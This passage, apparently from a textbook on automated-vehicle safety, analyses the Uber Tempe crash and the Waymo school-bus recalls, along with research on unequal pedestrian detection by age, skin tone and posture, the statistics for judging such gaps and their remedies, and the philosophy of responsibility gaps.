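If I is large and positive, giving z more weight would have increased the penalty on the missed child, so z may have contributed to the error. A picture of a half-hidden child labelled "no person in path" would often have a large, positive I. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The formula is very accurate for simple models. Suppose the model is the average of 100 measurements, the average is 20, and one measurement is 70. Removing that measurement lowers the average by 50/99, or about 0.505, and the formula predicts 0.5.

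Deep networks break most of the assumptions behind the formula. Training seldom stops at an exact minimum, and there are many minima, so retraining without z may lead to quite different weights. For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so developers have to approximate its inverse. The formula also assumes a small change, but an investigator may want to remove 10,000 doubtful pictures at once.

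Newer methods are designed to avoid these problems. At several saved stages of training, TracIn multiplies the slope for the training picture by the slope for the missed child, then adds up the products. With *Datamodels*, developers train many networks on random selections of the pictures, then fit a simple formula that predicts the child's score from the list of pictures included. TRAK needs less computation because it compresses the slopes and averages over fewer networks.

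None of these estimates should count as evidence until the developer has tested it by retraining. One test is to pick new random selections of pictures, predict the child's score for each, train on each, and compare the predicted ranking with the real one. A simpler test is to retrain without the 1,000 most suspect pictures, then without 1,000 random ones, and see whether removing the suspect pictures helps more. Large driving models are expensive to train, so developers can run the fewest checks on the models for which the approximations are most doubtful. All these methods rank only pictures in the training set, so they can't identify a picture that is missing from it, such as one of a child at dusk.

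### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system (ADS) to a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

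| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
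| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, and the automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type, but it gave unknown objects no goal. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that appeared stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a history, it assumed she would follow her lane and pass beside the car.

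The NTSB states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but according to its technical description, the software could predict from the movement of people away from a crossing that they would cross, even though it assigned them no goal. It could do this only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms and had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, during which the car would not brake while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would apply the maximum braking it was allowed only if that could still avoid the collision entirely. By then it could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert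 and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The delay looks like an obvious cause, but NTSB's speeds allow a rough check. When the delay began, the car was doing 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Full braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from that instant would have reduced the impact speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or about 18 mph.

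The software also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped much less than it seems, because the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. An earlier correct prediction would have helped most. If the software had predicted 2.6 seconds before impact that she was crossing, the car would have had about 50 metres, and it could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding either limit.

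Other changes might also have been enough. Uber's system automatically switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two companies thought the radars would interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Both companies had a stake in these findings. Uber had also kept an object's history after reclassification, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's system available, so its claim does not establish which change would have saved Herzberg.

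The unstable labels probably came from a learned component, since developers usually train classifiers of this kind. Most of the other weaknesses look like ordinary design decisions. People decided to discard the tracking history, to give unknown objects no goal, to delay the braking and to switch off the Volvo system. A better classifier would probably have prevented the crash, but so might a hand-written tracker that kept the pedestrian's past positions when her label changed. An assessor could have found the tracker's weakness by reading the design and asking what happens when a label changes, without understanding the classifier's weights. Test driving alone had not led Uber to fix it, although its cars had covered that route about 50,000 times.

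NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause, because she was distracted by her phone. She had been streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

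### Waymo and the school buses

In Tempe, investigators had one crash and a very detailed log. When an error recurs across a fleet, developers can repair it and count how often it happens afterwards, but that count can also be hard to interpret.

Every US state requires drivers to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had broken this rule in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, the school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November (Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed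 in front of the bus was still in the road.

In October, Waymo found an explanation for why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus, and reported it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release. Returning to the old prediction method or removing the feature would presumably have prevented it, but Waymo instead gave staying stopped priority over making way.

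Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, then filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after it had finished the repair. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so Waymo had not linked at least seven of them to the defect.

Austin ISD complained of five more violations that occurred after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, but that explanation no longer applied by December. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports the district's transport director as saying that two or three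 more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo's description of the cooperation as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was also looking at how well its cars recognised the buses' signals.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a case from 12 January 2026 with yet another cause. A Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The priority rule that Waymo had repaired played no evident part, so the same violation can continue for another reason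 even when a repair works as intended.

A short count of violations can establish little about whether a repair worked. In Austin, Waymo's cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week before the repair. Between 20 November and mid-January the district's total rose from 19 to 24, or five more in roughly five weeks of school, allowing for holidays. The old rate would have produced 7 or 8. At that rate, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in four, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. If the violations had stopped altogether, two weeks of school would have been enough to rule out the old rate, by the rule of three.

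Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". He had told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another. The comparison is unfair in one way, because a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver. But a fine cannot change a frozen model, so every car with the same software can repeat the mistake until the developer installs an update.

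In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This does not prove the repair failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards could be several times as long. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each.

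Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, and its cars still meet as many school buses in Austin as before, about 20 weeks of school without a violation would put the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. That would be good evidence that the cars now behave better, but it would not show which of Waymo's changes was responsible. Citations can also miss violations, because they depend on a camera catching the car and the police pursuing the case. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as saying that the query is also meant to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

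A company can reduce the danger before it knows the cause by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). After Waymo cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company had tightened its weather limits by April 2026 while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction that would keep Waymo cars off the road during the hours when school buses carry students, but Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

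Developers also have to decide when to lift a restriction. After trouble around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find the root causes. Waymo told NHTSA that it began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes before it had finished a remedy (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The later incidents may have had a different cause. But if an error occurs once a month across the fleet, nine days without one are likely even without a repair, and by the rule of three it would take about three months without an error to rule out the old rate.

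## Unequal detection of pedestrians and cyclists

Tracing one missed child to a shortage of dusk pictures explains only that failure. The developer also needs to know whether the software misses children more often than adults in general, which requires counting misses in both groups under the same test. Researchers who did this for several published camera detectors found a large gap between children and adults, and a smaller one between people seen from the side and people seen from behind. The evidence for a gap by skin tone is weaker than the early results suggested.

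### Measuring a gap

A detector marks each person it finds by drawing a box around them. Testers usually count a person as found if the detector's box overlaps the true one by at least 50%, where the overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A *detection disparity* is the difference between two groups' miss rates (MR), the share of each group that the detector fails to find:

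D = MR(children) − MR(adults)

The hypothetical braking function failed for 5 of 100 children (5%) and 20 of 1,000 adults (2%), so D is 3 percentage points and the failure rate for children is 2.5 times the rate for adults.

With only five missed children, the gap could be bad luck. A *two-proportion z-test* compares the gap with the size of gap that chance would typically produce if the function treated both groups alike:

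z = D / √( m(1 − m)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here m is the miss rate for everyone together (25 in 1,100, or 0.0227), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of children and adults. The square root comes to 0.0156, so z is about 1.92. If the function really missed both groups equally often, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 5.5% of tests. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant below 5%, so this one just fails. (The formula is an approximation that gets rough with so few misses. An exact calculation gives about 7%.)

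More data at the same miss rates would settle the matter, and it helps most to add people from the rarer group.

| Children tested | Adults tested | z | Chance of such a gap if there is no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.92 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.12 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.65 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.07 | about 1 in a billion |

A non-significant result does not show that there is no gap, and the original test is consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about −1 to 7 percentage points. In safety work, the developer also has to prove that the function is good enough for children. Five misses in 100 are consistent with a true miss rate for children of up to about 11%, so this test cannot support a claim that the rate is below 3%, regardless of how it compares with the rate for adults.

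### Disparity, unfairness and unreasonable risk

A disparity is a measured difference between groups. Calling it unfair adds the moral judgement that nothing adequately justifies the difference. A risk is unreasonable if it is too high by whatever standard the regulator applies, even if there is no disparity. For example, a function that misses 5% of adults and 5% of children has the same miss rate for both groups but is still too dangerous to sell. Any camera will miss people in dark clothing at night more often than people in white. Few would call that disparity discrimination, but the car may be driving too fast for how well its camera can detect people.

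These distinctions matter when a developer has to choose between systems. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested 33 older detection methods and found that the most accurate one missed children almost twice as often as adults, but still detected more of the children than the next-best method. A developer who wanted the smallest gap might reject it, and more children could be hit as a result. Making the software worse at detecting adults would also close the gap, without making children any safer.

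That is a good argument for judging each group's risk in absolute terms, but comparing groups is still useful. One principle requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. If human drivers in a city hit 100 adults and 10 children a year, and automated cars would hit 50 adults and 20 children, the total falls from 110 to 70 and the new system passes. Yet it doubles the danger to children, who have no say in the matter and can do less than adults to protect themselves. A separate limit for each group would catch this.

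A fairness rule borrowed from another field can mislead. *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) mentions the "four-fifths rule" of US law, which comes from hiring and treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. The braking function detects 95% of children and 98% of adults, a ratio of 97%, so it passes easily even though it misses children 2.5 times as often as adults. When success is the normal outcome, the comparison has to use failure rates.

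### Children and adults

In a 2019 study, Brandão labelled the people in a standard set of street pictures by apparent age and gender, then compared the published results of 33 detection methods across the groups. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The average gap was about 4 points, or 7 among those 24. Only two of the 33 methods used deep networks, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

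The agreement between so many methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 41 or so children (7% of the 589 people in the test). If several of those children happened to be crouching or running, most methods would have detected them less reliably. The pictures were also not taken from vehicles, and Brandão did all the labelling himself.

Li and colleagues avoided most of these weaknesses. They tested eight deep-learning detectors, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two people independently labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians, and a third settled disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, and all eight missed children more often than adults. The test included 591 children, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

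The 44% miss rate for children comes from research detectors tested on single images, so it is not an estimate of a commercial vehicle's miss rate. The results show that the detection gap appears across detector designs and datasets.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Faster R-CNN, one of the general detectors, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a difference of 21 percentage points and a ratio of about five. PRNet, built for pedestrians, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, a difference of 17 points and a ratio of about 1.4. PRNet looks fairer on both measures, but it missed more than twice as many children as Faster R-CNN.

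Li and colleagues report that rain made detection worse for everyone, and that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in the rain. The small sample is a better explanation for this than their suggestion that rain may marginally reduce the bias. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with only 20 children. PRNet's gap grew in the rain, from about 20 points to 22, but it was no longer significant because, by the z-test above, a gap of that size with 20 children gives a z of roughly 1.9.

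The evidence that darkness affects detection is more convincing. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night. In the first version of the paper, average miss rates for men and women were nearly equal by day, at about 20%. At night the detectors missed 36.55% of men and 40.05% of women, and all eight missed women more often. The later version still finds that low light puts women at a disadvantage, although the gap between men and women over all conditions is only 1.19 points. Neither set of results involved a moving car. A braking test at night would also show how far ahead the headlights reveal a person and whether the car can stop within that distance.

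### Skin tone

The best-known claim in this field is that driving software fails to detect dark-skinned people. It goes back to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which sorted pedestrians in an American driving dataset into lighter and darker skin groups using a scale that dermatologists developed to predict sunburn. The paper tested eight versions of two common detectors and scored them by *average precision*, which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it draws boxes where there are none.

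When a predicted box had to overlap the true box by 75% to count, the average score was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. When 50% was enough, the scores were nearly equal, at 92.0% and 91.4%.

If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is (1 − s)/(1 + s). The overlap drops below the stricter rule's 75% threshold once s exceeds one seventh, and below 50% once s exceeds one third. For a person who fills a box 60 cm wide, those limits correspond to errors of about 9 cm and 20 cm. The results therefore mostly reflect how tightly the boxes fitted, and much less whether the detector noticed the person. Loose boxes can still matter, since an error at the feet may distort the car's estimate of distance, but a car that places a pedestrian 10 cm too far to the left will normally still brake.

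Wilson and colleagues' test included only 100 people with darker skin, and they calculated that the score for that group could be off by 17 points. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin. They checked some other explanations and found that the gap remained when they left out people who were partly hidden, and was similar in daytime pictures alone. At night it reversed, but that result is based on 15 people with darker skin.

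The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues seemed to confirm the problem, reporting that the eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians an average of 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the later version, the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often, by an average of 0.44 points. With 789 dark-skinned people in the test, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3 points.

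Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for almost all of the original skin-tone gap. Their gaps were 30.71 and 28.03 percentage points, while the other six averaged about a quarter of a point. The miss rates for children also changed between the two versions, but only for the general detectors. All four have lower rates in the later version, with YOLOX's falling from 52.96% to 42.47%, while the rates for all four pedestrian detectors are the same to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that the team changed how it ran or scored the general detectors, and that the original procedure produced the large skin-tone gap.

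The better evidence at present is against a large average difference by skin tone in how often detection systems miss people, at least among those who are close and in plain view. It doesn't rule out a difference in a particular product, or at night, where the samples are small.

### Posture, cyclists and wheelchair users

A detector can do worse with people who are standing or moving in a certain way, as well as with people of a certain age or skin tone. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) studies 194,909 pedestrians photographed from vehicles in 31 European cities. The dataset already recorded the position of 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, so a program could classify everyone's posture without human labellers.

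Averaged over eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the overall miss rate was about 22%. It was 3.0 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6.3 points higher than for people with their backs to it. This matters because a person crossing the road in front of a car usually appears from the side. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for people with bent arms.

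In a sample this large, almost any difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report *Cohen's h*, which measures the size of a gap regardless of how many people were in the test:

h = 2 arcsin √MR₁ − 2 arcsin √MR₂

By convention, a Cohen's h of 0.2 counts as a small effect. The gap between side and back views averages 0.15, and the same formula gives 0.43 for the gap Li and colleagues found between children and adults. However, h suits common errors better than rare ones. If a system missed 3 in 10,000 children and 1 in 10,000 adults, h would be under 0.02, even though the system would miss children three times as often.

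The largest differences in detection occurred when people were partly hidden. Detectors' miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when the same joint was visible. The difference was about 12 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and about 5 for the head. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide a small child almost completely, so partial hiding probably adds to children's disadvantage on real streets.

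None of these four studies reported a separate miss rate for cyclists or wheelchair users. The results on hidden legs are a reason to test wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and, from some angles, behind the chair. Li and colleagues say that annotators cannot reliably identify disability in pictures taken from a vehicle, which is true of deafness but much less so of wheelchair use.

The miss rate may be too simple a measure for cyclists. The Uber software in Tempe tracked a woman for more than five seconds as she pushed a bicycle, but it kept switching between labels. Most tests would count her as detected. If a detector finds a cyclist but labels her a pedestrian, the planner may predict that she will move at 5 km/h when she is riding at 20 km/h. After two seconds, she would be about 8 metres from her predicted position. A test for cyclists therefore has to count wrong labels as well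 as misses.

### How development entrenches a gap

Nobody has to intend any of this. A gap can start in the data and survive every later stage of ordinary, competent development.

Unequal detection starts with who appears in the footage. In the pictures that Li and colleagues labelled, adults outnumber children 33 to 1. Brandão points out that children are often in school during working hours, when many pictures are taken. If the training pictures have the same mix, each reduction in the average penalty for adults counts 33 times as much as an equal reduction for children, and the training procedure adjusts the weights accordingly.

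Rarity doesn't explain every gap in detection, however. In the European pictures, people with straight arms were three times as common as people with bent arms, yet the detectors missed them more often. Back views were the rarest of the three directions but the easiest to detect. A developer who only counts pictures per group will overlook groups that are common but hard to detect.

Test sets leave out many of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues followed a common practice and labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, because annotators can't judge the age of people who are barely visible. But when developers use the same subset to decide whether a detector is ready, they don't test whether it can detect a child half hidden behind a van. Wilson and colleagues' figures show the effect of this selection on scores. One detector scored about 91% on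 large, clearly visible people under the looser overlap rule, and 56.9% on everyone in the pictures.

When developers average the miss rates that Li and colleagues report, weighted by the numbers of adults and children, the overall rate is about 24.3%, barely above the 23.75% for adults. Detecting children as reliably as adults would lower the overall rate by 0.6 percentage points. The team could achieve the same improvement by reducing the adult miss rate from 23.75% to 23.14%, which is probably much easier. If the team's target is the overall rate, it has almost no incentive to improve detection of children.

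Using a single threshold for everyone can widen the gap further. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested each detector at four thresholds. The table shows the share of all pedestrians missed and the gap between side and back views for two of the detectors.

| Threshold | CSP: all missed | CSP: side–back gap | Cascade R-CNN: all missed | Cascade R-CNN: side–back gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% | 5.8 points | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
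| 0.25 | 25.1% | 10.1 points | 5.6% | 2.5 points |
| 0.50 | 35.8% | 12.0 points | 8.1% | 3.6 points |
| 0.75 | 52.2% | 13.6 points | 10.8% | 4.1 points |

The detectors find many people seen from the side but give them lower confidence scores. When developers raise the threshold to avoid needless stops, they lose these detections first. The optimiser that tunes the braking function uses only the total number of missed people, so it cannot account for who they are.

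Finally, the cars collect training data for the next version only where and when they already drive. A fleet that serves business districts on weekdays will record plenty of office workers. Keeping cars away from schools at drop-off time protects children, but it also leaves those children out of the training data. The way developers select clips can widen these gaps. If the car saves a clip only when the software detects a person with low confidence, it will save nothing when the software fails to detect a child at all.

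### Size, lidar and repeated views

The gap between children and adults may reflect size rather than bias, because children cover fewer pixels and every detector does worse with small objects. Li and colleagues found some support for this. The children in their pictures tended to have smaller boxes, and so did the people the detectors missed. Brandão still found a gap among people who were near the camera and mostly visible, but this does not rule out size, because a child is smaller than an adult at the same distance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with people at least 110 pixels tall. All the gaps kept their direction and changed by less than 1.5 points on average, so size does not explain the gaps by posture, but they did not look at age.

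To settle the question, researchers would need to compare children and adults whose boxes have the same height. If the gap disappeared, size would be the whole explanation. The detector would still miss children more often on the road, because a car encounters children and adults at the same distances. A person of height H at distance d appears f × H/d pixels tall, where f depends on the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels and a detector needs 50 pixels to work reliably, it can detect an adult of 1.75 metres from 35 metres away, but a child of 1.10 metres from only 22. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves about 1.5 seconds to recognise the adult and decide to brake, but only 0.6 seconds for the child. If size is the cause, developers can predict the gap and design for it with a sharper camera or a lower speed.

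Another reply is that many automated vehicles also carry *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, so it should help most with the gaps that grow at night. Brandão acknowledges this limitation, but adds that the data used to train lidar detectors may also contain too few children. Smaller bodies also reflect fewer pulses. None of the four detection studies tested lidar, so how far it narrows the gap is an open question. Lidar can't help the many cars whose emergency braking relies on a camera, like the hypothetical car.

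A car's detector also processes many pictures of each person as the car approaches, so it can miss someone in one picture and still detect them in the next. How much this helps depends on why the detector fails. Suppose it misses 5% of pictures of children. If every child has an independent 5% chance of being missed in each picture, the chance of missing the same child ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. If the detector misses the same one child in 20 in every picture, because of an unusual coat or posture, more pictures don't help. A test of single pictures would give a miss rate of 5% in both cases. Real detectors will fall somewhere between the two, and developers can find out where by counting the people the detector misses until it is too late to stop. That count, separated by group, would be far more useful than any of the single-picture rates.

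### When the car sees someone and does not stop

Even a vehicle that detects all groups of people equally well must still decide whether to stop for them. Some researchers now give part of that decision to general-purpose language models, hoping that the models' common sense will help in unusual situations. Human drivers are a poor example to learn from, because in an American study Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether language models show a similar bias.

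One test of models that read text used written descriptions of 3,157 real traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. Any mention of personal characteristics was removed, and copies were then made that differed only in an added detail, such as the pedestrian's gender, religion or disability. Any difference in how often a model chose to stop must then come from that detail.

Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of the scenes when the description omitted the pedestrian's gender and in 61% when the pedestrian was described as female. It stopped in only 10% of the scenes when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. Other models were much more consistent. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability except paralysis, for which it stopped 95%. GPT-4o, the only large model in the test, nearly always stopped, and its few significant differences were around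 half a percentage point.

Models that process images needed a different test, because nobody can photograph the same scene twice with only the pedestrian's ethnicity changed. Yoldas and colleagues asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and needed the car to stop. If the model answered yes, they separately asked it whether the car should stop and how it would classify the pedestrian's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop for 7% of the pedestrians it classed as "fair white" and for none it classed as dark-skinned.

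The low stopping rates are more alarming than the difference between them, because a car that so often failed to stop when a pedestrian needed it to would be an unreasonable risk to everybody. Depending on the model, the typical stopping rate ranged from 1% to 30% in scenes where the model had just classified the pedestrian as needing the car to stop.

The title's claim that the models can *inherit* human biases goes further than the results. Qwen-3 stopped less often for women than for men, while Qwen-3-VL, a related model that reads images, stopped more often for women (35%) than for men (28%). If both had learned the habits of human drivers, they would probably agree. The text test does establish that irrelevant details can change a model's decision, which is reason enough to test for such effects. The image test is weaker evidence because the model's guesses about a person may depend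 on the street in the background.

The study has other limits. Apart from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, the models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The scenes came from driving datasets, but Yoldas and colleagues did not train the models to drive, and each model judged one description or still picture at a time, with no vehicle involved. A camera cannot show that someone is autistic or Christian, so some of the added details would never reach a real car's software. Gender could reach it, since the image model that wrote the scene descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender in about 250 of 3,346 cases without being asked. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering such information out before the decision, because models tended to stop more often without it, but they have not yet tested this.

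### What remedies have achieved

The simplest remedy is to make errors on the rarer group count for more in training. Wilson and colleagues tried this by multiplying the penalty for errors on dark-skinned pedestrians by 2, 3, 5 or 10. With a factor of 3, the score under the strict overlap rule rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin. Both groups gained, contrary to the common assumption that fairness requires giving up accuracy. The gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1, and this may be due to chance, because scores varied by 2 or 3 points between training runs. A factor of 10 did no better. The remedy mostly failed to close the gap, but it was still worthwhile because it improved detection of dark-skinned pedestrians.

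Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a small version of YOLOv12, a general detector, further on pictures of pedestrians, with mixed effects. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart fell from 12.6 points to 6.8, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 points to 11.5. They correctly conclude that the extra training reduced bias for most attributes, but the gap that grew is the one that affects people crossing the road. A developer who monitored only the average gap might have missed the increase.

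Better detectors tend to have smaller gaps in percentage points. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate in the European study and the smallest gaps. But at a threshold of 0.25, its gap between side and back views was 44% of its overall miss rate, compared with 40% for the much less accurate CSP. General improvement protects everyone, including the groups that are hardest to detect, but these results give no sign that it spreads the remaining danger more evenly.

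Developers can also change the threshold by changing the optimiser's penalty for missing someone. Suppose that lowering the braking function's threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 reduces the misses from 20 adults and 5 children to 16 adults and 2 children, but doubles the needless stops from 10 to 20. If every miss and every needless stop carries a penalty of 1, the total penalty rises from 35 to 38, and the optimiser keeps 0.70. If the penalty for missing a child is raised to 3, the total falls from 45 to 42, and the optimiser selects 0.60.

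A lower threshold only for children would not work, because the car would have to recognise a child before applying it. The car can determine its location and the time, so it could use a lower threshold near schools and playgrounds when children are likely to be there. The four detection studies did not test thresholds set by place and time, and the numbers above are invented, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

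A requirement for each group would change what developers have to work on, though it would not improve any detector directly. With a 3% limit for children as well as for all pedestrians, the team could no longer meet its target by improving results only for adults. Choosing the groups is difficult. Age, direction of view, lighting and partial concealment, with two values each, already give 16 combinations, and some will contain very few people. Li and colleagues found only 68 children among more than 4,000 people in their European night-time pictures. Collecting more would take money, and Brandão notes that some countries may also restrict photographing children. It makes sense to begin with the combinations most likely to end in a crash, such as a half-hidden child who steps out at dusk and is visible only from the side.

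If the detector cannot meet the limit for such a group, the developers can still lower the car's speed. In the example of the 1.10-metre child, reducing the speed from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 14 metres to 5. The car then has about two seconds to detect her instead of 0.6, with the same camera and weights.

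## Whether human responsibility shrinks when software is learned

If a car brakes too late for a small child, somebody has already decided how fast it could drive and how many children it could acceptably fail to detect. The company may still object that nobody wrote the rule that failed, since the weights came from training and the threshold from an optimiser. Some philosophers think such an objection can be sound, and call the result a *responsibility gap*, where harm occurs and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it.

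### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a car hits a child half hidden behind a van because the hypothetical braking function failed to detect the child, and better labels would have made the car brake. Anyone whose different action would have prevented the crash has *causal responsibility*, including the worker who skipped half-hidden children when labelling the pictures. The head of safety has *role responsibility* for checking the labels, a duty that comes with the job and exists even if nothing goes wrong. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether other people can fairly blame or credit someone for what happened. *Legal responsibility* is whatever a statute or a court imposes, such as a prison sentence or an order to pay damages.

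A person or company can bear some kinds of responsibility without the others. The labeller helped to cause the crash but may deserve no blame if the labelling instructions never mentioned half-hidden people. An insurer can owe the family money without having done anything wrong.

Moral responsibility also includes *answerability*, the duty to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects. A manager who releases the software after thorough tests still has to justify the release, but deserves blame only if the justification is poor. Learned software could therefore make blame harder to justify without reducing anyone's answerability.

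### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) made the best-known version of the argument in *The responsibility gap*. He draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza for the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternative actions. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. For example, a user who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

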